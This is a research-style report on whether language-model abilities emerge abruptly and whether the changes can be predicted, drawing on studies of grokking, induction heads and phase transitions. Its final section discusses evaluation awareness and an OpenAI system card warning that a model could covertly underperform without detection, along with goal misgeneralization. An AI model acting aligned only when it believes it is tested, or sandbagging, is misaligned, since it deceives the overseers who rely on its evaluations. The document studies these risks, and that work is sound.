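Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, in an interview that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his co-authors are more careful in the paper. They claim only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

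### Thresholds that survive a smoother measure

If the measure causes a jump, a continuous measure should remove it. On two large collections of exams it did not.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its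 loss fell to about 2.2, after which its scores began to rise.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score started to improve before the threshold, but the models were not yet learning answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by spreading its confidence evenly, and no model scored better than 0.75 before the threshold. This makes LaMDA's smooth Brier curves weaker evidence of steadily growing ability than they appear to be.

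In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that scores on MMLU and a common-sense test began to rise sharply at a threshold even when they used a continuous measure based on probabilities.

Du's threshold is a kink in the curve, where flat scores start to climb gradually. Magnetisation follows a similar curve when a magnet cools through its critical temperature, but many ordinary curves also have this shape, so it does not show that there is a critical point.

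A loss of 2.2 is also not a universal threshold, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens. Developers who train on other text therefore can't compare their figures with Du's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports later work in which loss corresponded to ability across different model sizes, designs and even ways of splitting text into tokens, provided the training text stayed the same. Du and colleagues add that larger scales won't necessarily bring further thresholds.

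One can also accept Schaeffer's arithmetic but dispute how reassuring it is. Snell and colleagues point out that people often care about all-or-nothing results. A program with one wrong character, for example, may not run. In such cases the rise from 0.03 to 0.35 in the table has real consequences even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. As with the steps of a cyberattack, though, someone who tracked the chance per token could have anticipated the rise.

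### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most of these plots use a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds. The seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did badly.

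To see how this can produce a jump, suppose a successful run scores 80%, a failed run scores 0, and the share of successful runs at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%. The average score then rises fairly steadily, from 8% to 32%, 48% and 72%, but the most common score jumps from 0 at the two smaller sizes to 80% at the two larger ones. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump, and its position will depend partly on luck. Judging by the average alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that a medium-sized model can half do the task, when each model either can or can't.

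The real experiments showed much the same pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and others a jump. In a counting task, the average score across all runs fell over some ranges of size, even though the successful runs kept improving.

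Rosie Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its largest loss on any single token, which changes continuously with the model's predictions. The runs still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

One change was abrupt across the runs as a whole. The smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. When depth reached three layers, or width reached two attention heads per layer, some runs suddenly became highly successful, with no intermediate size at which all the runs were mediocre. One-layer networks added numbers of familiar length perfectly but failed on longer ones at every width tested. This supports the idea that an ability can require a minimum size. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a developer who trained many small models might see the ability in a few of them long before it became typical.

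Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies stayed near zero and others scored at least 25%. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level at 10%.

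Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the copies that scored near zero were failing to produce valid answers. The team cites earlier studies that also attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. Du's threshold may therefore partly reflect models learning this format rather than a sudden gain in knowledge of law or physics.

The Qwen copies shared almost all of their original training, so this experiment cannot show how much separately trained large models would differ. If those models differ as much as the small ones, a forecast for the next model should give a probability of success as well as an expected score.

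### Forecasting a single score

A developer could try to predict a model's test score by forecasting its loss and converting that into a score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why this often fails for multiple-choice tests. The score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options, which scaling laws for loss don't forecast.

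For example, suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't options. The right option is the most likely of the four, so the model's answer is marked correct. A larger model gives the right option 6%, one plausible wrong option 8%, and the other two 1% each. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though the probability of the right option has tripled, which is the kind of improvement a scaling law would predict.

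Schaeffer and colleagues followed individual questions through each step of this calculation, using five families of models and twelve sets of tests. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated strongly (above 0.75) with training computation. This was true of 40% of questions after they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, and of fewer still after they scored answers as right or wrong. The Brier score did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options. A measure without artificial jumps can therefore still be hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to fit scaling laws for the wrong options as well.

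Averages over dozens of tests follow clearer trends than individual scores do, which helps to explain why an index such as Epoch's can look steady. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on the relation between loss and task scores. It found that the relation was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases, even after the scores were suitably transformed. It also found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists some of the other shapes, including scores that get worse with scale and scores that fall and then recover. It says that well-chosen measures remove some of this irregularity but not all.

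The hardest case for a forecaster is a task on which every existing model is still guessing, because the scores contain no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information from such models. They fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model leaves chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so the ability shows up in weaker models. More examples move the threshold further. Snell and colleagues describe the score by

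score = g + s × max(L* − L, 0)

where g is the score from guessing, L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, L* is the loss at which scores leave chance, and s is the slope after that. They found that L* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D roughly as

L* = k(log D)^q + r

with k, q and r fitted to the data. They then extend this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives a prediction for models that nobody has fine-tuned.

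They tried it on four tests that larger models could already do, including MMLU and mathematical word problems, using only models that still scored at chance. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. This is less precise than it sounds, because according to the original Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times as much computation, if developers divide it optimally between parameters and data.

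In some cases Snell and colleagues could predict an ability accurately using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed for it to appear. If developers triple their computation every year, that gives about fifteen months' notice. This is useful for a regulator or a safety team, but a factor of four is very small compared with the factor of ten thousand in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The method also requires examples of the task, so somebody must already suspect that the ability might appear.

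### Abilities gained by reinforcement learning

Most of these results concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning (rewarded practice). Pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model gains from this, so a threshold such as Du's can't show when an ability will appear during this stage. *Small-Scale Experiments* adds that forecasting task scores also involves the difficulties of tuning every earlier stage of training.

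Exact-match scoring could also cause a real jump in ability if developers use it in training and reward only completely correct answers. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so a moderate difference in skill beforehand could decide whether the training works at all. Suppose models from the earlier table try a problem with a ten-token answer 16 times. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.7 the chance is 37%, and at 0.9 it is 99.9%. Rewards for partial progress would weaken the effect.

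In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao describes another way reasoning might improve in stages. The model first becomes reliable at individual steps. It then begins to explore different plans, and training can concentrate on the planning that had been limiting its performance. Zhao proposes modelling this as a transition that depends on the reliability of the steps and the variety of the plans, but presents this modelling as future research.

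### What a claim of emergence should survive

In the same book, Zhao treats emergence as a hypothesis to test, since calling a jump emergent doesn't explain it. Anyone claiming emergence has to specify the series of models, the questions and the measure, because changing any of the three can create or remove a jump.

One way to check whether a jump is real is to use a continuous measure and enough questions to detect rare successes. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappears under this check, so it was largely an artefact of measurement. Du's thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval remain, so the choice of measure cannot explain every case.

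Researchers should also separate easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones, and four models of increasing size score 60%, 50%, 40% and 60% on the easy half and 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% on the hard half. The overall score stays at 35% for the first three models and then jumps to 55%, which hides the improvement on hard questions at every step.

The prompt needs a similar check. A model that succeeds after seeing solved examples may be working out the task from them, and might fail with instructions alone. Zhao recommends comparing results with examples, with instructions only, and with neither. Rosie Zhao's experiments are another reason to repeat the training with different seeds where practical. The minimum depth her team found for long addition held up across hundreds of runs and under a continuous measure. This makes it better supported than any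 of the jumps reported in 2022, though only for a tiny network on an artificial task.

Wei and colleagues described emergence as a phase transition, which calls for stronger evidence than a steep curve. Zhilin Zhao would require an order parameter and a limit in which the change becomes sharp. In practice, researchers would check whether the transition narrows in a regular way as the system grows, as it does in magnets, and four or five models on a plot are too few to establish that.

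The most demanding check is to look for a new mechanism inside the model. Researchers would have to identify a component that predicts the ability, then show that the ability disappears when they disable the component and returns when they restore it. Ideally they would also have a mathematical model that predicts where the threshold lies. Experiments on the network itself are needed to show what changed, because better scoring can show only whether a jump is an artefact.

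## What makes a network change abruptly, and whether it gives warning

Researchers understand abrupt change best in networks much smaller than a language model, where they can solve the equations of training or work out how the trained network computes its output. Even a network that only multiplies and adds can show almost no progress for a long time and then improve quickly.

### Plateaus and jumps in deep linear networks

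A deep linear network is a stack of layers in which every neuron outputs a plain weighted sum of its inputs. Stacking layers doesn't expand what the network can compute, because several weighted sums in a row amount to a single one, but it does change how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact equations for the course of training.

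Suppose the network has one input, one output and two weights in a row, u and v, so that it multiplies its input by a = uv. The right multiplier is s, and the loss is ½(s − a)². Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate that depends on how strongly that weight affects the loss:

du/dt = v(s − a)/T and dv/dt = u(s − a)/T

where T is a time constant that gets smaller as the learning rate rises. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other one. If they start out equal they stay equal, so u² and v² both equal a. Since da/dt = u(dv/dt) + v(du/dt), it follows that

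da/dt = 2a(s − a)/T

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. In between it is fast. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/T))

where a₀ is the starting value. It reaches half its final height at t = (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

A network with many inputs and outputs learns many components, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. The strength s of a component reflects how much of the training data it explains. If each component starts at 0.001, one of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about 1.04T and one of strength 1 at about 3.45T. If the network has just these two components, its loss starts at 8.5 and falls to about 0.5 by 1.5T. The loss falls by only another 0.06 between 1.5T and 2.2T, then drops again as the network learns the weaker component.

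The plateaus come from depth. With a single weight, the equation is da/dt = (s − a)/T, and every component reaches half height at 0.69T, regardless of its strength. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) applies this contrast to a network that learns facts about living things. The difference between animals and plants explains more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so a deep network learns it first, in a distinct stage, while a shallow network learns both at about the same time. This order follows from the deep network's equation, whereas Michaud and colleagues had to assume that models learn the most useful skills first.

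The equation also shows that the weaker component gives warning of the second drop. It grows exponentially from the start, rising from 0.001 to about 0.003 at 0.5T and 0.007 at T. An observer who measured it twice could work out its growth rate, which is 2s/T early on, and predict the second drop more than 2T before it came. But the growth from 0.003 to 0.007 lowers the loss by less than 0.005, while the stronger component lowers it by about 5 over the same period, so someone who watched only the loss would miss the warning.

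Long plateaus also require small starting weights. If a₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the weaker component reaches half height at 1.1T. Saxe and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks show similar plateaus and rapid transitions in simulations. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, deep linear networks also model some kinds of self-supervised learning well. Neither point proves that a given plateau in a language model has this cause.

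### Grokking and hidden progress

Grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, also has a long plateau. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in networks that learned modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They trained each network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

As Barez and colleagues recount, Neel Nanda and others took such networks apart in 2023 and found the method they had learned. It uses trigonometry. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 is an angle of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can get from the separate angles to the combined one with identities such as

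cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and this works for sums it has never seen.

Once they knew the network's method, Nanda and colleagues could define progress measures, which are numbers calculated from the network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. They applied these to copies of the network saved earlier in training and found that the trigonometric circuit had grown steadily throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped when the circuit was complete and replaced memorisation, and training then removed the leftover memorising parts.

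Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why training would replace a memorising solution with a general one. Developers often use weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a circuit that gets the same answers with smaller weights has an advantage. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that memorising uses one unit of weight per training example, while the general method uses 500 units however many examples there are. The general method then uses less weight once there are more than 500 examples. Varma and colleagues predicted two effects from this account and then found them in experiments: "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability, and "semi-grokking", in which it generalises late and only partly. Other researchers have produced or removed grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, as one might expect from the deep linear case.

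This is good evidence that a score can change abruptly after gradual growth inside the network, but weaker evidence that anyone could have warned of the change, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished circuit to know what to measure.

Two findings from language tasks make it less likely that hidden progress is limited to clock arithmetic. Chen and colleagues studied models that learn to fill in missing words. Attention to grammatical relations appeared during a sharp fall in loss, and scores on a grammar test improved only afterwards. When they suppressed this attention pattern, the grammatical ability appeared later, which suggests that the pattern helped to cause it. Zucchet and colleagues found that, during a plateau, models formed the circuits they use to recall facts, before rapidly getting better at recalling them.

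### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied mechanism that forms abruptly in language models. An attention head lets the model use information from other tokens while it processes the current one. It gives each position in the text a weight and passes along a weighted average of the information stored at those positions.

Continuing a repeated pattern takes two attention heads in successive layers. In the text "A B C A B", the first head attends from each token to the one before it and stores that token's identity at the current position, so the position of C now records that B came before it. The second head, called the induction head, attends from the latest B to the position that records a preceding B, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next.

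Neither head is much use alone for this task, because the second searches for and uses labels that the first supplies. Similarly, each of the weights u and v in the linear network changes slowly until the other has grown. Other researchers have argued more generally that abilities which need several specialised parts to interact are likely to improve suddenly once the interaction works.

Olsson and colleagues dated the change by measuring how much a model gains from having more earlier text to use. They subtracted its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. If the losses were 3.0 and 2.6, for example, the score would be −0.4. If a model improved equally at both positions, its score would stay the same, so the measure mostly excludes general improvement. The score changed abruptly as induction heads formed.

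To test whether one change caused the other, Olsson and colleagues also altered the network's design. They built the first head's contribution into the attention calculation, so that a single layer could do the whole job. One-layer models then acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. If the two changes had only coincided, altering one would probably not have affected the other.

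An abrupt change may still come from many small ones. In controlled experiments, Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and that their contributions were largely additive. The ability improved sharply even though no single head did. A monitor designed to detect one component switching on could miss such a change.

### Percolation and the joining of scattered facts

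Some abilities depend on linking many separate facts. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training a small GPT-type model on an invented language. The language had a grammar and rules of meaning that limited which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The standard version had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Each entity had a random 15% of the properties in its class. The model mostly practised writing sentences freely, but also practised unscrambling sentences and writing sentences that contained given words.

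The model learned in three stages. Within about 100 training steps, it produced grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to doing so perfectly. The loss dropped at that point, and soon afterwards the model suddenly got better at the two narrower tasks. Later, it began to learn which descriptions suit which entities.

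In the last stage, the model generalised. If it had only memorised the pairs it had seen, it would have scored about 15% on average on the test of descriptions, and 20% at best. It scored 30–35%, so it had learned that some unseen pairs were acceptable.

Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation, the theory of when scattered links join into one connected network. In their graph, each entity and each property is a dot, and a line joins each pair the model has learned. If the model has learned that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer is tall, a path runs from lawyer to walking, and the model may infer that lawyers can walk. When there are few lines, the dots form only small clusters, and most such inferences are impossible. Past a certain density of lines, one cluster contains a large share of the dots.

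A rough calculation gives the density. Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and each possible line is present with probability p. An entity connects to about pK properties, and each of those connects to about pE entities, so a round trip multiplies the number of entities reached by p²EK. If this factor is below 1 the spread dies out, and if it is above 1 it continues. The threshold is therefore

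p = 1/√(EK)

at which point there are about √(EK) lines. For 100 entities and 10,000 properties, that is 1,000 lines out of a million possible ones. Four times as many properties would require twice as many lines.

This is a second-order transition because the largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing. Below the threshold, adding up the round trips from one starting entity gives an average reach of 1/(1 − p²EK), which is 1.3 entities at half the critical density, about 5 at 90% and about 50 at 99%. Anyone who could inspect the graph would see the clusters growing well before they merged, but a test of inferences between distant facts would show much less of this growth.

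To check the theory, Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and measured when the model started to generalise. As predicted, the training required grew in proportion to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties took about twice the training. However, the theory does not give the number of training steps the network needs to learn one pair, so it could not have predicted the step at which generalisation began in the first experiment.

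Unscrambling descriptive sentences followed a different pattern. The training needed before the model improved at this task grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times the properties took eight times the training. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this exponent, although they expected some delay because the model also has to learn how to apply what it knows about the classes. The theory therefore predicted when the model would acquire the underlying knowledge much better than when it would acquire a skill built on that knowledge.

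### Fit against complexity

The explanations so far depend on the details of a task. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, offers a general rule for when one solution should replace another. Its main results are Bayesian. Every possible setting of a network's parameters gets a weight according to how well it explains n examples, and the results describe which region of settings holds most of the weight. They don't describe how a network changes during training.

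Two things determine the weight of a region. The first is how well its best setting fits the data, which contributes a factor of e^(−n × loss). The second is how many settings nearby fit almost equally well. With n examples, the ones that count have a loss within about 1/n of the best. In many regions the volume of settings within a distance ε of the lowest loss shrinks as ε^c, so the second factor is about n^(−c). Multiplying the factors and taking the negative logarithm gives

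free energy ≈ n × loss + c log n

and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most weight.

The number c, called the local learning coefficient, measures a solution's effective complexity. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters that all matter, c is d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the parameters leave the output the same, so c can be much smaller. Simpler solutions have a lower c and lie in broader basins, so their parameters don't need to be set as precisely.

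Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 than a simple one and a c higher by 20. The complex solution overtakes the simple one when 0.01n is greater than 20 ln n, which happens beyond about 19,800 examples. The switch is sharp. At 19,000 examples the simple solution is ahead by more than 1,000 to 1, and at 20,600 the complex one is ahead by a similar margin. Only the ranking of the two solutions has changed. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) worry in *You Are What You Eat* about a case in which the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one is what the developers wanted. Training might then settle on the simple one even if unlimited data of the same kind would single out the intended behaviour.

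Gradient descent, which developers use to train networks, may not find the region with the most weight. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which gradient descent seemed to agree with the Bayesian calculation. Small transformers learning to solve regression problems first approached a general solution with a lower estimated c, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. This order would match the Bayesian calculation if more training steps acted like more examples. Grokking networks memorise first and generalise later, probably because memorising is quicker to learn and the formula does not account for speed.

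Researchers can estimate c in a trained model by randomly moving its parameters near their current values and measuring how the loss changes. Hoogland and colleagues did this throughout the training of small transformer language models. These models first learn pairs of neighbouring tokens, then longer sequences, and then develop induction heads. The trend in the estimates of c changed at points that matched identifiable stages in this development.

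This is encouraging because, unlike Nanda's measures, the estimate does not require knowing what mechanism is forming. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers matched the changes in c to known events after training had finished. Nobody has yet shown that c can predict a transition.

### A copy head that appears in one jump

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) give the most complete calculation of an abrupt change in an attention mechanism. They study the first of the two heads in the induction circuit, the one that looks back one position. The network has one layer and one head. It receives sequences of random tokens and, for every position, has to output the token immediately before it. For the first position, the right answer is the last token in the sequence. The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences.

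Two order parameters describe the head's attention. One measures how strongly the head attends to all positions equally, and the other measures how strongly it attends to the previous position only. Equal attention helps somewhat because it reveals which tokens are common in the sequence. If 10 of 25 tokens are As, A is a sensible guess for any position. Copying is better because it gives the right answer every time.

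They then calculate which values of the two numbers are most probable after training on P sequences. As in singular learning theory, this involves a trade-off. Attention patterns that predict the right tokens fit the data better, but weak, simple patterns are more probable before training. The fit to the data counts for more as P increases.

The result depends on how the network turns its scores for each position into attention weights. Most transformers use softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Linear attention, a simpler variant that theorists often study, uses the scores directly, apart from a constant. The two kinds of network go through different stages:

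| Training sequences | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No useful attention | Equal attention to all positions |
| 100 | Equal attention to all positions | Equal attention to all positions |
| About 300 | The copy pattern starts to appear | Jump from equal attention to copying |
| 800 | Clear copying | Clear copying |

With linear attention, the strength of equal attention rises continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order. The predicted onset is at about 23 sequences, though Lavie and colleagues describe it as happening at about 100 in their experiments. The loss then levels off. From roughly 300 sequences, the copy pattern gradually becomes dominant. This change can look steep on a plot, but it is a crossover with no critical point.

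Softmax removes one of the two order parameters. The weights must add up to 1, so any attention the head gives to the previous position reduces the attention it spreads equally over the rest. Only the strength of copying remains free, and it has two local optima, values from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. At the low value the head spreads its attention almost evenly, and at the high value it mostly copies. At about 300 sequences the high value becomes the better of the two, so the most probable strength of copying jumps in a first-order transition and the loss drops with it.

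Lavie and colleagues checked the calculation by training networks in the usual way and by sampling networks at random according to their probability. The order parameters and losses agreed closely with the theory. Some linear-attention runs got stuck in a worse solution, and the researchers left these out of the comparison, but every softmax run reached the better one. When they varied the sequence length and the number of different tokens, the jump moved approximately as their formula predicted, so the theory could locate an abrupt change for tasks of different sizes.

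### Why one transition gives warning and another does not

A physical picture makes the difference between the two cases clearer. Imagine a ball in a valley, with small random shocks pushing it about. The ball's position is the order parameter, and the shape of the valley depends on the amount of training data. If Λ is a large number that stands for the size of the system, the spread of the ball's movements is given by

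variance = 1/(Λ × curvature of the valley floor)

As a second-order transition approaches, the floor flattens and the ball wanders more widely before it settles somewhere new. If the floor's curvature falls from 1 to 0.01, the variance of the ball's position becomes 100 times larger. An observer could measure this growth before the transition.

Before a first-order transition, the valley holding the ball can keep its shape. What changes is the depth of a second valley somewhere else. The ratio of the probabilities of the two valleys is

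e^(Λ × difference in depth)

With Λ = 1,000 and a difference in depth of 0.01, the deeper valley is about 22,000 times more probable. The most probable position therefore moves to the second valley as soon as it becomes even slightly deeper than the first. The ball's movements in the old valley may show nothing unusual beforehand. Lavie and colleagues therefore argue that softmax attention gives no precursor, and call the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

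Their derivation shows only that the order parameter itself need not give any warning. Other measurements might. In the magnet of the report's opening section, an experimenter who suspects that the opposite state has become more stable can flip a patch by force and see whether it spreads. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that a copying solution exists could start a network in that state, train it on different amounts of data and see when it stays there. Lavie and colleagues were also able to calculate where the jump would come, so a theory of a system can predict a change even when it is impossible to anticipate by watching the system.

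The result is compatible with grokking, where the circuit grew gradually before the score jumped, because the two studies compared different things. Nanda followed one network over training time, while Lavie and colleagues compared the end states of networks trained on different numbers of sequences. A network trained on 310 sequences could learn to copy gradually during training, even though one trained on 290 would never copy. Progress measures could then detect the gradual learning in the first network, but studying the second would not reveal that 20 more sequences would have enabled it to copy. Other theorists have modelled grokking itself as a first-order transition in two-layer networks.

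Both axes matter for large language models. During training, a developer can inspect saved copies of the model as often as the budget allows, and grokking suggests that looking inside them is worthwhile. A developer who has a finished model and wants to predict how the next, larger one will behave is in a position closer to that of someone with the 290-sequence network. The two axes also partly overlap in language-model training, because each step usually brings new text, and neither study covers that case.

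The copy-head theory also simplifies by assuming a very wide network, long sequences and random tokens. It assumes the head is trained directly on copying, whereas a language model learns to copy as a by-product of predicting text. A real induction circuit also has a second layer, and Lavie and colleagues think the first thing to find out is whether adding one changes the type of transition. A large model has many heads, and if they jumped at different points, as skills do in Michaud's account, their combined effect could be gradual.

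Still, the result rules out the generalisation that some internal measure always moves before an ability appears, even though hidden progress preceded the jump in grokking, in grammar and in the recall of facts. For a standard component of language models, in a setting simple enough to calculate, the natural measure of progress barely changes until the jump.

### Early warnings made in advance

Nearly all the evidence for early-warning signals is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues stress. Researchers analyse a finished mechanism, define a measure of it, and find from saved copies of the model that the measure changed before the ability appeared. This makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because it starts from transitions known to have happened. A measure that often changed without a new ability following would produce false alarms, but studying only cases where the ability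 did appear would not reveal them.

Growing fluctuations are the classic sign of a second-order transition, but Lavie and colleagues know of only one machine learning study that uses them, by Hennick and Corlouer in 2026. Such a signal would be attractive because an observer could look for a general loss of stability without first working out the mechanism. However, it would not show which ability was about to appear, and it could miss first-order transitions altogether.

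Some methods do make forecasts in advance, but mostly about easier questions than when a new ability will appear. Biderman and colleagues used smaller models and partly trained copies to try to predict whether a model would memorise a particular passage before they trained it in full. They argued that a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means paying for a full model that leaks the passage.

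Jones and colleagues forecast rare harmful behaviour in a finished model. A model that gives dangerous chemical instructions once in a million requests will probably look safe in a test of a thousand, but will fail about a hundred times in a hundred million uses. The researchers found that the highest probabilities of such behaviour in a sample of requests grow predictably as the sample gets larger, which let them extrapolate from a small sample to up to a thousand times as many requests. A failure can therefore seem sudden after release even though the model has not changed, and tests before release may have been able to predict it.

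For new abilities, Snell's fine-tuning method comes closest to a real forecast. It can predict abilities in models trained with up to about four times the computation of the models it uses. Variation between training runs limits any such method. Van der Wal and colleagues trained language models repeatedly with different random seeds and found that abilities usually appeared at similar stages, but some runs differed substantially. A warning signal tuned on one run could therefore appear late in the next, or not at all.

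In a fair test, researchers would choose the internal measure, the level that counts as a warning, the ability it should predict and how far ahead, all before training starts. They would then train several models, count false alarms as well as correct warnings, and compare the results with a forecast from ordinary test scores. Changes in behaviour during fine-tuning, which can also be abrupt, would need separate tests. A developer who wants to act on the warning must also decide in advance whether to stop training, change the data or go back to an earlier copy of the model. Barez and colleagues found published demonstrations of individual steps of this kind, but no complete system working at scale.

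## Whether alignment holds as capability grows

Researchers could measure abilities such as copying, grokking and adding long numbers because every question had a right answer. Alignment has no set of right answers to check against, so researchers need a number to stand for it before they can test whether it changes abruptly. Most use the share of a model's responses that a judge considers misaligned.

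If scale alone caused an abrupt loss of alignment, this share would rise steeply between two models that differed slightly in size but were otherwise trained the same way. As with emergent abilities, the rise would have to appear in repeated runs and under a continuous measure. The larger model would also have to stay competent, because a model that recommends a dangerous dose after confusing two drugs shows a loss of skill rather than a change in its goals.

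### Why alignment is harder to measure

The judge is usually another language model, which scores each response from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned). Researchers commonly count a coherent response as misaligned if it scores below 30. Like exact-match grading, this cut-off can make a steady change look like a jump. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls in equal steps from 75 to 60, 45 and 30. The share of responses scoring below 30 rises from 0.1% to 2%, then 16%, then 50%.

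The overall rate of misbehaviour can also stay the same while the kinds of misbehaviour change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored eight kinds separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and found that models with almost the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. For example, if deception rose from 2% to 18% of responses while flattery fell from 20% to 4%, the average would not change.

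The most important situations are also the hardest to test, because developers cannot safely give a powerful system a real chance to overpower them. They have to simulate one, and models increasingly recognise simulations. Pachocki wants future systems to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, but a test that the model recognises covers only the case where it believes it is supervised.

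As Selsam warned, test results could then improve while alignment stayed the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 10% of tests, it will misbehave in 18% of them. A later model with the same tendencies that recognises 95% of tests will misbehave in only 1% of them, but still in 20% of real situations. Its developers would see a large improvement in testing, and then alignment would appear to collapse after release.

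The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment results. In another passage, quoted by Transformer, OpenAI writes that if Astra covertly did worse than it could, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was doing this on safety-related tasks it didn't like.

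### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

The earliest experiments largely avoided these difficulties because they used simple game-playing agents whose intended goals were precisely defined. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In one game, CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training always lies at the far end of an obstacle course. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but headed for the end of the course instead of the coin.

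*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a second game, in which the agent has to open boxes with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. In a version with plenty of keys, the agent still collected them skilfully, although most no longer helped it open boxes.

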